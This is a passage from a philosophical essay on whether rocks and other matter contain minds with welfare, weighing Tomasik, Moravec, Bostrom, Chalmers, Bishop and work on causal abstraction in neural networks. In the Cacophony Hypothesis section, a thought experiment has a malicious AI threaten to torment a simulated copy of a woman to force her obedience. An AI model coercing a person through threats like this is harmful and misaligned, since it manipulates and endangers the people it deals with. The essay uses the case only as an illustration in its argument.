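Even if the tilt is exactly zero, the council might have a reason to investigate. Suppose a perfectly reliable study could tell it whether blasting would help or harm the rock. Without the study, it builds the dam, for an expected gain of 1,000 years. With the study, there is a 50% chance that it learns blasting would help and builds the dam, for a gain of 10^12 + 1,000 years, and a 50% chance that it learns blasting would harm the rock and leaves the valley alone. The expected gain is then about 500 billion years. Even a study with only a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the answer would be worth about 500 years, half the benefit of the dam.

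So even if building has an expected effect of zero on the welfare of matter, that welfare can still be ethically relevant if the council can also investigate it. These figures rely on the same enormous stake, and Tomasik's two objections apply to them too. It's also hard to see what the study would measure. For joke interpretations, the discovery might be a proof that happy minds systematically take fewer bits to specify than suffering ones, or the reverse. For conscious matter in general, the work so far is philosophical. For example, Coleman (2025) raises questions in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?* about the wellbeing of the conscious subjects that panpsychism seems to place inside human bodies.

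Knowledge could also do harm through other people's use of it. A council that can ignore a study's result won't expect to lose by getting it for free, but others may use the result for purposes the council opposes. Tomasik, who wants above all to reduce suffering, worries that if most people came to believe physics was happy on balance, they might try to create more of it. He also thinks our descendants might increase both happiness and suffering in physics in the far future, and that this could be worse than anything else intelligent beings ever do. He is therefore unsure whether people who share his values should promote concern for matter.

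## The argument that nothing people do can change the total

A council that ignores the rock because it knows nothing about the minds inside might one day learn something about them and have to reconsider. It wouldn't need to worry about this if W, the total welfare in matter, were the same with or without the dam. *Invariance* is the claim that W is the same either way.

One reason to think that people cannot change the total is that matter may already contain every possible mind under some interpretation, so nobody can add or remove one. Another is that the amount of experience may depend on something that physics conserves, such as energy.

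### Minds that nobody views

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at the first idea by thinking about a simulated person in a simulated world. The computer gives no outward sign of her joys and pains. Her life would seem the same to her whether its builders stored the data as charges on chips or marks on a tape, and even if they ran the program slowly or with long interruptions.

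A weather simulation needs a second program to turn its internal numbers into pictures. If the programmers store the numbers too strangely, the translation becomes too slow to be useful. But Moravec argues that a simulation containing its own observer needs no translation, because she experiences her life whether or not outsiders can view it. He also finds no point at which a translation becomes too contrived to count, since one that is impractical today may be easy with a better computer. He therefore accepts every mathematically possible translation, including a giant lookup table that pairs each state of a process with a view of some world. Such a table exists for any process and any world, so a clock can simulate a world if a book describes what happens in that world at each tick. Even the clock is unnecessary, because a reader can turn the pages at any pace.

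Moravec's argument goes further than Putnam's, which required a physical object whose states don't repeat. Moravec concludes that possible worlds exist independently of matter, as Plato thought numbers did, and that a brain, a robot and a novel are all ways of looking at them.

Moravec (1999), in *Existence as Ascription*, defends the same view with a story. An experimenter creates a conscious AI in a virtual world and builds a translating box to talk to it. He dies and the box is destroyed, but the computer keeps running. Years later, somebody finds his notes and builds a new box, and the AI gives a long account of its life in the meantime. Moravec infers that the AI had been its own observer all along. He then reasons that if we allow one undiscovered interpretation of this kind, we must allow every interpretation that contains a self-aware observer.

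The story is convincing for the computer. The AI can describe the missing years because the machine kept a record of them, and anyone who worked out how it stored its data would get the same account. But the builder of a translating box for a rock would have to put the life story into the box, so the box could produce any story. An interpretation isn't contrived just because nobody has discovered it yet, so someone can accept that the AI had a life nobody observed without accepting that the rock did.

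Moravec admits that his view has "scary moral implications". If people only look at worlds that exist anyway, mistreating a person should be no worse than choosing a cruel action in a video game. He says that someone who builds a realistic simulation of people in pain is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist who writes about distressed characters: "The suffering preexists in the underlying Platonic worlds; authors merely look on." He applies this to secure physical enclosures as well as simulations, so it would cover flesh-and-blood prisoners in a sealed bunker.

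He still thinks cruelty usually matters, because with each choice people select the world they must then live in. The effects of a cruel act in a book mostly disappear if the reader forgets it, but the effects of physical acts spread and can't be undone. Tormented minds might also escape from a simulation and cause trouble outside. On this account, the victim's pain is never itself a reason against torturing him. A torturer who expected to die the next day and had sealed the bunker well would have little reason to stop.

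Moravec also gives some possible worlds more weight than others when he predicts what a person will experience. To explain why the laws of physics seem so stable, he says that people exist in many possible universes but are most likely to find themselves in the simplest ones. If some worlds may also count for more in ethics, the fact that every world exists doesn't settle how much suffering there is.

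### The Cacophony Hypothesis

*The Cacophony Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that running a simulation can't bring a new consciousness into existence. If simulated people are never conscious, this is obviously true. If they can be, then the data in a computer amount to a mind under some rule of interpretation, and the essay asks why only the rule that engineers happened to choose, R, should work. A rule that first reads 11 as 1 and 00 as 0, and then applies R, seems just as good. The essay then considers stranger rules, ending with one under which the single digit 1 stands for an entire person named Alice.

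The author compares running a simulation to writing a book in Borges's Library of Babel, a fictional library that already holds every possible book, so that the writer only points to a place on the shelves. Moravec uses a similar library but observes that finding a book there takes as much effort as writing it, since the reader has to choose every letter. The same is true of Alice and the digit 1, because whoever states the rule has to supply everything about her.

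The essay then considers whether copies count separately. If two copies of a mind are one mind, simulating a mind that already exists adds nothing. For the case where each copy counts separately, the essay gives an example in which a malicious AI threatens to hurt a simulated copy of a woman unless she obeys it. Whatever the AI does to the computer's memory, a rule other than R turns the same data into the opposite experience. Hurting the copy under R therefore rewards a copy under the other rule, and the AI can choose only which copy to show her.

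Suppose, for example, that the AI has only two options and the only possible results are pain and joy. Then there are exactly four rules.

| Rule | Result if the AI hurts the copy under R | Result if the AI rewards the copy under R |
|---|---|---|
| R | pain | joy |
| The reverse of R | joy | pain |
| Always pain | pain | pain |
| Always joy | joy | joy |

Each column contains pain twice and joy twice, so the AI's choice makes no difference to the total. More generally, with m options and n possible results there are n^m rules, and each result comes from n^(m-1) of them whichever option the AI takes.

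The calculation works only if every rule counts equally. If R counts for more than the others, hurting the copy under R adds to the suffering. The calculation also requires finitely many rules, and the author believes there are infinitely many. A commenter under *The Cacophony Hypothesis* pointed out that nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many hypotheses, because each would get zero. We therefore have to favour some hypotheses, and the commenter would favour those that are simple to encode. The commenter ignores the minds in everyday objects because their encodings are too weird to care about, and rejects the idea that these minds cancel through some symmetry.

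Another commenter asked what a simulation lets people find out. If a computer is simulating Alice, we can examine it to learn her favourite flavour of ice cream. We can't learn this from a pebble, because to write down the rule that turns the pebble into Alice we must already have worked out the answer. The commenter suggested a formal test: a physical system computes a fact only if a description of the system shortens the proof of that fact. A calculator passes the test for long multiplications. An encrypted simulation that nobody can read also passes, because a proof may begin by writing down the key. A third participant objected that the length of a proof depends on the language used to describe the physics. The reply was that translating between languages adds only a fixed length, which matters little when the computation is long.

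Other replies concerned brains. One commenter reasoned that if people are biological computers, and no computation can create a new consciousness, then a baby can't have one. The author could answer that the baby's mind, like every other, already existed. But then the conclusion would apply to people as well as simulations. A torturer couldn't add to the suffering in the world by changing his victim's nerves, any more than the AI could by changing its transistors.

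The author is cautious about the conclusion and warns that the essay may contain mistakes. The author also anticipates an argument from moral risk: if simulated minds can suffer after all, ignoring them could be disastrous, while treating them too well would do much less harm.

### Whether a second copy adds anything

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in the same state, down to the last atom. According to *Duplication*, the brains produce two experiences, one each, while according to *Unification* they both produce the same single experience. Bostrom leaves aside whether there would be one person or two.

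The difference matters to someone who is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Duplication is true, copying the brain adds a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make the copy, whereas if Unification is true, it adds no pain. The simplest argument for invariance relies on Unification. On this argument, every possible experience already occurs in matter under some interpretation and counts once however often it occurs, so nobody can add to the total.

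Bostrom's main objection to Unification comes from cosmology. The universe may well be infinite, and random local processes have some chance of producing a human brain in any possible state. In an infinite universe, every such state would therefore occur somewhere with probability one, whatever people did. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause pain or pleasure, and any ethics concerned with the experiences people cause would be empty. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that people can affect what experiences there are, so he accepts Duplication.

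Defenders of invariance face this difficulty even if the universe is small. If every joke interpretation yields a real mind, a single large rock contains all the experiences that Bostrom's argument needed an infinite universe to supply. Unification would then make it impossible to hurt anybody.

Bostrom's other main argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers get a reading of 3.1 because their instruments fail or they hallucinate. A reading of 2.7 is still evidence that the temperature is 2.7, because that reading is far more common if the temperature is 2.7. But if Unification is true, each exact experience occurs only once. There are presumably as many possible ways of experiencing a reading of 3.1 as a reading of 2.7, so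 neither reading is more common, and nobody can learn the temperature by measuring it.

This objection also applies to the second argument in *The Cacophony Hypothesis*, which counts copies but weights all rules equally. If the number of minds that see 3.1 doesn't depend on what the world is like, seeing 2.7 again provides no evidence, and seeing a rock provides no evidence that there are rocks. The argument for invariance begins with facts about physics and computers that people learned by observation, so anyone who accepts its conclusion loses the reasons for believing its premises.

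Unification also has odd consequences for individual brains. Bostrom imagines a brain that starts producing experience at 10:32 pm, when it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere else, and stops at 10:34 because its next states have already occurred in a distant galaxy. He found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined swapping the parts of two identical brains, piece by piece, until each brain was where the other had been. He took this to support the view that there is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom replies that there could be two separate streams of experience throughout the swap.

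Duplication also allows the amount of experience to vary by less than a whole mind. Bostrom describes a computer whose components follow their rules only with a certain probability, but which by luck completes every step of a conscious program. With perfectly reliable components it would produce one mind, and with completely random ones, none. He sees no plausible sharp boundary between these cases, so he suggests that a computer in between might produce 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same one. If he is right, we could know that a certain pain occurs somewhere in a rock without knowing how much of it there is.

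### How a defender of invariance can respond

One response is that Bostrom believes in Duplication because he wants ethics to survive. In a reply to an April 2008 mailing-list message about the paper, Bruno called the ethical argument "wishful thinking". He held that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are common and others rare relative to where a person already is. He admitted that showing this would require solving the "white rabbit" problem of explaining why people's experience is orderly and not full of absurd events.

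The accusation is too quick, because Bostrom can reply that people have better reason to believe that torture adds to the pain in the world than to believe Unification. It also doesn't address the argument about the background radiation. If an act can make agony rarer, the quantity that matters is no longer fixed, so Bruno's account preserves ethics by giving up invariance in the sense the council needs.

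A defender could accept that nobody can change the total and find other reasons to be kind, as Moravec does by appealing to the agent's own future, but it's better to restrict the claim. In the notation used for cancellation, the total is T = N + J, where N is welfare under natural interpretations and J is welfare under joke interpretations. The defender can say that only J is fixed and that N changes whenever somebody stubs a toe. Ordinary ethics then still applies, and ordinary evidence still counts, provided that joke interpretations carry too little weight to outweigh what natural observers see.

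There is a decent reason to think J might be fixed. A rule that ignores the rock and computes a mind's whole history by itself fits the rubble after the blast as well as it fitted the cliff before. If the rule's weight is the same in both cases, blasting makes no difference to that mind. But the defender would have to calculate whether all the weights stay the same when people rearrange matter. It isn't enough to point out that every mind is present both before and after.

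### Whether energy fixes the amount of sentience

Tomasik asks whether conservation of energy might fix the amount of sentience in physics, but he doesn't defend the suggestion. The idea concerns simple processes, such as the movements of electrons. It wouldn't apply to joke interpretations, since a book that describes a complicated mind uses no more energy than one that describes a simple mind.

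The suggestion requires sentience to depend on energy itself and not on what the energy does. Tomasik mentions Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the minimum is a hundred times lower, so one joule can erase a hundred times as many bits. The joule remains as heat either way. If sentience depends on computation, people could therefore create much more sentience without creating any energy.

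A defender would also have to say which energy counts. Moravec remarks that at the largest scale the negative energy of gravitational fields cancels the universe's matter, so the total is zero. If total sentience matched total energy, there would be no sentience. A defender would presumably exclude gravitational energy, but the remaining energy isn't conserved by itself, because gravitational energy turns into motion and heat when, for example, a boulder falls.

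Even if these problems have answers and the amount of sentience is fixed, the balance of good and bad could still change. A person with a toothache may be awake for sixteen hours whether or not she sees a dentist, but she will have a much better day if she does.

We can write the welfare in matter as W = Σ e_k v_k, where e_k is the amount of energy in form k and v_k is the welfare per unit of that energy. Suppose the rock and the explosives together contain 100 units of energy, all in a form with a welfare of -1 per unit, so W = -100. If the blast converts 30 units into a form with a welfare of +1 per unit, W becomes -70 + 30 = -40, even though the total energy hasn't changed. In general, converting one unit from form j to form k changes W by v_k - v_j. So if people can convert energy from any form to any other, W is fixed only if every form has the same welfare per unit.

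The conservation of energy does not imply that. Tomasik himself wonders whether processes in the sun might be more painful than those in asteroids, or whether dense stars might contain less suffering than diffuse ones. He thinks it almost absurd to try to rank such processes at present. But if any of these differences are real, people could in principle improve the welfare of matter without changing the amount of energy.

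Electric charge is a closer physical model for invariance. Processes that create charged particles create equal amounts of positive and negative charge, so the net charge stays the same. If happiness and suffering always arose in equal amounts, their balance would be fixed too. But nobody has found such a law for feelings. If one held everywhere, including in brains, relieving the pain of the man's kidney stone would have to cause an equal loss of welfare somewhere else.

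Tomasik also considers whether human action might make no lasting difference because, over a long enough future, random fluctuations might assemble a superintelligence that did whatever our descendants could have done to physics. He replies that our descendants' actions could still matter for an astronomical number of years before that happened. Also, if there were several ways to change physics permanently, whoever acted first would choose among them, and a mind that arose by chance might choose differently from our descendants.

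### When the total is infinite

In "Infinite Ethics" (2011), Bostrom discusses another reason the total might never change. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, it contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad. People can affect only a finite amount of either. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite number leaves an infinite one unchanged. A theory that ranks actions by total value then implies that no available action is better than any other. Philosophers call this *infinitarian paralysis*.

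In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) describe the threat this argument poses to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important. The usual case for longtermism appeals to the enormous number of lives the future may contain. But if that number is infinite, many of the theories behind the case seem to imply that even vast effects on the future can't make the world better.

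Most writers on the subject conclude that something is wrong with the theory. Imagine an endless row of people with toothache, each with a welfare of -1, and a dentist who can cure the first of them. The total is negative infinity whether she treats him or not. But if she does, one person is better off and nobody is worse off, so the outcome is better. The total is therefore the wrong way to compare these outcomes.

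*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists several ways to change the theory. The leading one, expansionism, adds up value in a particular order and compares the running totals. For the row of patients, the totals are -1, -2, -3 and so on without treatment, and 0, -1, -2 and so on with it, so treatment is better by 1 at every point. Another way is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that change when we add 1. A third is to consider only a limited part of the world.

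These changes have drawbacks. Expansionism needs an order in which to add things up. The patients stand in a row, but the interpretations of a rock have no natural order. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention exponential discounting, which gives each year a fixed fraction of the previous year's weight. If that fraction is 99%, an endless future with one unit of suffering every year has a total of only 100 units, so a finite improvement changes the total again. But a benefit 1,000 years from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, which is hard to accept for anyone who cares about people equally whenever they live. Bostrom thinks the available repairs work only partly and have serious side effects. Even so, he and the others treat paralysis as a problem to solve, and don't conclude that curing a toothache is pointless.

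If the welfare in matter were infinite, their repairs would help the council, but only if the blast made some particular mind better or worse off. The dentist's patient is better off even though the total stays the same. Under the version of invariance in which every mind is already present, however, nothing the council does makes anyone in the rock better off.

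## The views that reject these arguments

Tomasik doesn't think the council can rely on cancellation, ignorance or invariance to dismiss the rock, because matter may have feelings that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could alter. Chalmers would let the council ignore the rock for the simpler reason that it contains no human-like minds. Bishop and others deny that the right computation is enough for a mind.

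### Suffering as a matter of degree

Someone could accept that atoms are faintly conscious and still deny that they feel anything good or bad. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik replies that "suffering" and "happiness" are graded concepts, like "consciousness". He finds no point at which a process becomes too simple to be slightly conscious, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to pain. He also accepts that everything is very slightly alive and beautiful, if we define life and beauty broadly enough.

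Tomasik compares two protons repelling each other with a hand jerking away from a hot stove. The bare reflex may involve no more feeling than the repulsion, but a burn can have many further effects in the brain, which make it more "neurally famous", in his phrase, and hence more conscious. He then imagines a repulsion that affects many neighbouring systems and leaves lasting traces for physicists to find, and asks whether that would make it "physically famous".

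The comparison leaves out how the effects of a burn guide behavior once they spread through a brain. The person can warn a friend or buy oven gloves, whereas the traces in a rock don't guide anything. Tomasik can accept this because he claims only that the two cases differ in degree, and he thinks the difference in complexity is astronomical. *If Matter Matters*, one of the few discussions he has found of the ethics of panpsychism, concludes that electrons deserve no moral consideration even if panpsychism is true.

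Tomasik accepts adding up weighted values, since the formula is his own, but he denies that the values must come in equal and opposite pairs. A joke interpretation can turn agony into bliss because we choose what each state means, but electrons repel each other however we interpret them. Simple processes like this need not have an opposite of equal value, and he expects seeking and aversion to balance only roughly.

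### How a civilisation might change matter

Tomasik also denies that the total is fixed. He suggests that temperature might affect the amount of mind in physics, because a cold system can erase more bits with the same energy. He is unsure how to count the result. For example, the waste heat might have some moral status of its own, and then a less efficient computer could matter more per operation.

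Improving the quality of these experiences looks harder. He thinks people would have to change matter in bulk, because a machine that looked after every atom would itself contain many atoms. If processes in the sun turned out to be more painful than those in asteroids, a civilisation could speed up the conversion of solar matter into heavy metals. If energy was more painful than matter, it could slow down nuclear fission. He offers both only as illustrations.

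Tomasik's most drastic example is triggering a change in empty space itself. Physicists have considered the possibility that the universe is in a "false vacuum", a state with more energy than the lowest one available. If some region dropped to the lowest state, a bubble with different constants of nature would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Tomasik says triggering this seems a very bad idea, partly because the new vacuum might contain even more suffering. If it did turn out to help, he thinks a civilisation could wait until it was about to die out anyway, and should make sure that the change wouldn't harm distant aliens. Triggering it would presumably take collisions more than a million times as energetic as those in today's particle accelerators. He thinks physics may offer other ways to change matter that nobody has thought of.

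He pays so much attention to empty space because it will last a very long time. On a generous estimate, computers could keep running for 10^200 years. Even empty space contains energy, and on some theories it would keep fluctuating for about 10^(10^(10^56)) years before a new big bang occurred. The second period is about 10^(10^(10^56)) times as long as the first, since subtracting 200 from an exponent that large makes no noticeable difference. Unless each fluctuation has almost exactly zero value, fluctuations will matter more in total than everything intelligent beings ever do.

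Tomasik recognises that this calculation is fragile. Sean Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the quiet space of the far future won't fluctuate in this way. If we live in a simulation, its programmers may have left out most of the physics. Particles may also be ripples in fields that fill all of space rather than separate things, and it isn't obvious how to add up the experiences of a field. Even if the calculation is correct, it raises the stakes without showing which changes would help.

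Tomasik limits how much of his effort goes to physics. He suggests giving 10% of his resources to the clear suffering of higher animals, 25% to insects and other creatures whose sentience is more doubtful, 40% to digital minds in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative cases, such as fundamental physics. He imagines each concern as a party in a parliament. When a policy would help one party and hurt another, they bargain, and each gives way on what matters less to it. He offers the percentages as a plausible split and doesn't derive them. Someone who maximised expected value would have to give physics nearly everything or find a reason to disregard it, and the parliament avoids both. So far, the 25% has gone to work such as writing the essay. In the council's case, similar reasoning might justify some research into the rock, but would hardly justify cancelling the dam.

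### Why a rock might run no programs

Chalmers argues that Putnam's proof fails because implementing a computation takes more than a match between the computation's states and one stretch of a system's history. The system must go reliably from each state to the right next state, and it must be one that would have done so in other circumstances. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the example of multiplication. A device that once went through states we can label "3 × 3 = 9" hasn't multiplied anything unless it would also reliably give the right answer for other numbers.

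Putnam's mapping of the rock covers only the six minutes that actually happened. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:02, it would have entered a physical state that the mapping doesn't assign to Q1, Q2 or Q3, so we can't say that the rock would have followed the automaton's rule.

As Bishop explains, Chalmers himself found that a system with only a clock and a dial can satisfy this condition for any automaton without inputs. With the dial at 1, the clock's readings stand for one history of the automaton. If that history misses some of the automaton's states, the readings with the dial at 2 stand for a history that starts from one of the missing states, and so on until every state is covered. The system then follows the automaton's transitions whatever state it starts in. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to be the basis for a theory of mind.

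Chalmers replaces them with *combinatorial state automata*. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, each with its own value and its own rule for how that value changes. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must influence each other as the rules require. If the automaton has a component for every neuron in a brain, a rock would need a part for every neuron to implement it. He says this places "a very strong constraint" on the system.

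Bishop reports that a contrived implementation of even a trivial machine with inputs would, within a few steps, need more states than there are atoms in the known universe. For example, a machine that receives a 0 or a 1 at each step has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible input sequences after 300 steps. This number alone doesn't rule out such an implementation, since 300 ordinary switches also have 2^300 combined settings. It is much harder to find parts of a rock that affect each other in the right way under every sequence than to find enough states.

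If Chalmers is right, a joke interpretation of a rock has a weight of exactly zero, so the rock contains no human-like suffering to cancel, however many overlapping systems we count. He also denies the invariance argument's premise that every mind is already present in matter, because people can build and destroy systems with the right structure. His conditions are less helpful in the case of the man with the kidney stone. Relabellings like Stoica's also preserve the transitions that could occur but never do, so some opposite interpretations of a brain might still meet his conditions.

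### Deleting the branches a program never uses

Bishop objects, first in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), that branches a program never enters can't affect what it feels. Suppose that a robot, R1, looks at a red card for one minute and experiences red. Its program contains many forks, so it would have done something else if the card had been green. We now remove the forks one at a time, replacing each with a direct jump to the branch that the program was going to take anyway. The result, R2, behaves exactly as R1 does during that minute but couldn't have responded to green.

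If unused branches matter, R1 experiences red and R2 may not. So at some point, removing a branch that never ran must have changed the experience. Bishop rejects this because he accepts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's principle that two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity have the same conscious experiences, if they have any.

Ron Chrisley replied in 2006 that the activity isn't the same, because R1 carries out a test at every fork and R2 doesn't. Bishop answers with four more robots, each with a red card in front of its sensor. They all run the same program, which reads a number from memory and tests whether it is zero. In robot A, the number comes from a working sensor. A red light always shines on robot B's sensor, robot C's sensor is stuck on the reading for red, and the engineer has wired robot D's memory so that it always holds that reading. The program reads the same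 number in all four robots, so Bishop thinks that if A experiences red, D does too. But a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, could remove D's test because the test has only one possible result. Bishop thinks a robot's experience can't depend on which compiler the engineer used.

A defender of Chalmers can resist this argument. The wiring is part of the robot, and D would have registered red even if someone had shown it a green card, so it is reasonable to doubt that D sees anything. The experience might also shrink gradually as the forks disappear, like the mind in Bostrom's unreliable computer, without any single deletion ending it.

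But it is still hard to explain how idle parts contribute. Campero and colleagues note that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. They cite Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. They also mention a possible reply, that a neuron can carry information by staying silent, much as a zero can in a list of numbers. However, if a surgeon removed a neuron that was going to stay silent anyway, the other neurons would still receive no signal from it, so this reply doesn't show that removing it would matter.

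If Bishop is right, Chalmers can't distinguish the robot from the rock by pointing to things the robot might have done.

### The work left for the interpretation to do

The forum post that contrasted the Chinese room's rulebook with a rule about popcorn contains another argument against minds in rocks, one that doesn't rely on unused branches. Putnam's method lets the whole numbers run any program, because we can let 1 stand for the first step, 2 for the second, and so on. But somebody has to work out the steps first, as with the pebble and Alice, and the computation happens then.

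Computer scientists often solve one problem by translating it into another, which saves effort only if the translation is easier than the original problem. If someone multiplies two numbers on a calculator and writes the answer on a doorstop, this doesn't show that the doorstop can multiply. But reading a computer's voltages takes far less work than the calculations themselves, so the computer must be doing the calculations.

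The post also argues that a mapping for every possible program would require a solution to the halting problem, the problem of telling in general whether a program will ever stop, which Turing proved that no program can solve. This part of the argument fails because a day in a person's life is finite, and a mapping can exist as a mathematical object even if nobody can calculate it. The main argument also can't depend on how hard a rule is to discover, because brains think even though nobody has written down the rule that maps their states onto a computation.

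A better test, similar to the commenter's test about shortening proofs, is how much computation it would take to apply the rule if we had it. Suppose it takes 10^20 steps to compute a day of a simulated woman's life from scratch. If we can read the day from a computer's memory in 10^15 steps, using the computer saves almost all of that computation. Using a rock saves none of it if reading the day from the rock still takes 10^20 steps.

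This test differs from Tomasik's weights, which depend on the length of the rule and not on how long it takes to run. His formula could therefore give an enormous computation with a short description a fairly large weight in a rock that did nothing to carry it out. If we counted only the work the rock saves, that weight would be zero. A rule that ignores the rock would fit the cliff and the rubble equally well, as the defender of invariance says, but neither would contain the mind that the rule describes.

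### Neural networks that match every algorithm

Chalmers's conditions concern what would happen if a system were in a different state. Researchers can test this directly in neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units, because they can change any number inside a network and see what happens. They want to know which algorithm, or step-by-step method, the network has learned.

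Researchers often use *causal abstraction*, which requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states such that changing corresponding states has corresponding effects. To test a map, they run the network on one input and replace some of its internal values with its values from another input. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding change. The map's accuracy is the share of tests in which the outputs match.

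Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any neural network perfectly matches any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. The proof assumes, roughly, that the network gives the right answers, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has layers that don't lose information.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on finishing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found maps with 100% accuracy even for untrained models with random settings, which couldn't do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. This suggests that a map's simplicity, though perhaps not its mere existence, is evidence of what a network has learned.

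Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard the theorem as an even stronger argument than Putnam's, because the maps cover interventions as well as the actual history. Their example of what a translation can do is a circuit that receives two shapes and two faces. It must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The obvious method is to check the shapes, check the faces, and compare the results. Their circuit checks the shapes but calculates the answer directly from all four items, so no part of it checks the faces. We can still infer whether the faces match from the shape check and the answer. If the shapes match, for instance, a yes means the faces match and a no means they differ. Under this translation, the circuit implements the obvious method.

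The theorem fixes the inputs and outputs in advance and leaves only the steps in between open to interpretation, so it doesn't imply that rocks, which don't answer questions, have minds. It matters more for things that behave like people. If a painful algorithm and a pleasant one could produce exactly the same behaviour, a network that matched one would also match the other under some map. Chalmers's conditions wouldn't distinguish between them, so the choice would depend on how much weight each map should get.

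Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks store information. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can, for example, rotate and stretch the space of internal values, and the theorem doesn't apply to these. But there is evidence that some networks store information in other ways, which linear maps may miss. If researchers allow more complicated maps, they have no principled way to decide how complicated the maps can be.

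Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains what a system does. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If we explain her success by the obvious method, we would expect her to succeed again when arrows replace the faces. That prediction is reliable only if the method corresponds to how her mind works. A contrived map that fits her past answers gives us no reason to expect anything about arrows. Geiger and colleagues think the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

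This gives Tomasik a sensible way to set his weights, since he already regards consciousness as something people attribute to systems. The joke interpretations of a rock predict nothing, so they would get practically no weight. The approach is less useful to someone who thinks there is a fact about whether a network is in pain. Geiger and colleagues say that a good explanation depends partly on what people want to know, but whether a network is in pain presumably doesn't depend on that.

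### The popcorn argument against computationalism

Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, doubts that any principled rule can determine which computation a physical system performs. In 2017, he asked people to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. The moving popcorn simulates a person being tortured under one contrived mapping from its motion to a computation, but not under another. He argued that if minds are computations, there is no clear answer to whether the person who shook the bag tortured anyone.

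Johnson was criticising Tomasik and his colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute, which worked on reducing suffering. Tomasik agrees that physics doesn't determine which computation a system performs. Johnson replied that, if so, people who disagree about whether something suffers can't settle the matter. He prefers a theory in which every experience corresponds to an exact mathematical object, and he conjectures that more symmetrical objects correspond to more pleasant experiences. On such a theory, the popcorn's physical state determines what it experiences, if anything, and our choice of mapping is irrelevant.

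The AI researcher Jessica Taylor replied with a rule that a physical system contains a computation if and only if the system would behave differently if the computation had a different result. A working calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8, and it would show 54 if 7 × 8 were 54. But the popcorn would land in the same places whatever the result of the torture victim's computation, so by this rule it doesn't contain that computation.

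Since 7 × 8 can't be 54, the rule needs a theory of *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what else would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Taylor acknowledged that nobody has a general theory of them. Johnson objected that if the computation changed, we could choose another interpretation of the popcorn to match. This doesn't answer Taylor, because her rule depends on whether the popcorn itself would move differently, and on Johnson's own account it wouldn't.

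Taylor's rule may not exclude opposite interpretations of a brain. In Stoica's device, AND and OR are so closely linked that a change in the result of one would presumably change the result of the other, and the device would respond to both. If a man's pain had an opposite interpretation linked to it in the same way, his brain would pass Taylor's test for both the pain and its opposite. The rule would then exclude the popcorn's minds but would not remove the threat to ordinary ethics.

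Taylor also argued that computationalism could do without a precise rule. If a sequence begins 000000000, most people expect another 0 because that continues the simplest pattern. But which pattern is simplest depends on the language used to describe it, and in a strange enough language the simplest continuation is 1. We can't prove that the strange language is wrong without relying on another language, yet people make predictions without worrying about this. Taylor thinks a mapping under which popcorn contains torture may be strange in the same way. This is a good reason not to abandon weights just because they aren't perfectly objective. It gives less support to the claim that happiness and suffering cancel exactly, since a slightly different language could make them unequal.

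People who reject computationalism, such as Johnson and Bishop, deny the first premise of the cancellation proof, that a system's welfare is a weighted sum over interpretations. Without it, we can't produce a happy counterpart by choosing a different mapping, and we have no reason to think that matter already contains every possible mind. But a rock could still have experiences for purely physical reasons. Integrated information theory, for instance, measures consciousness by how the parts of a system physically affect each other. Tomasik notes that under this theory, even hydrogen ions have a little consciousness.

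Campero and colleagues describe three small networks analysed under this theory. Each has three binary units and switches on its output after counting eight signals. They behave identically when seen from outside, but their units are connected differently. The theory assigns the first network a high level of consciousness and the second a lower one. It assigns the third none as a whole, because that network splits into two smaller systems with a low level each. So if the theory is right, rewiring a system can change how much consciousness it contains, and a fixed total would need further explanation. The theory's measure of consciousness also doesn't measure whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Someone who abandons computationalism to avoid concluding that the rock contains minds could still face Tomasik's question about whether its matter is happy.

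## Does every suffering interpretation have an equally weighted happy counterpart?

Giving up computationalism is one way to escape the cancellation argument, but many people will want to keep computationalism. If they also accept Tomasik's weighted sum, the proof of cancellation works only if every suffering interpretation has a partner with exactly the opposite value and the same weight. The first condition depends on what makes an experience good or bad, and the second depends on how we measure simplicity.

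### How behaviour favours one interpretation

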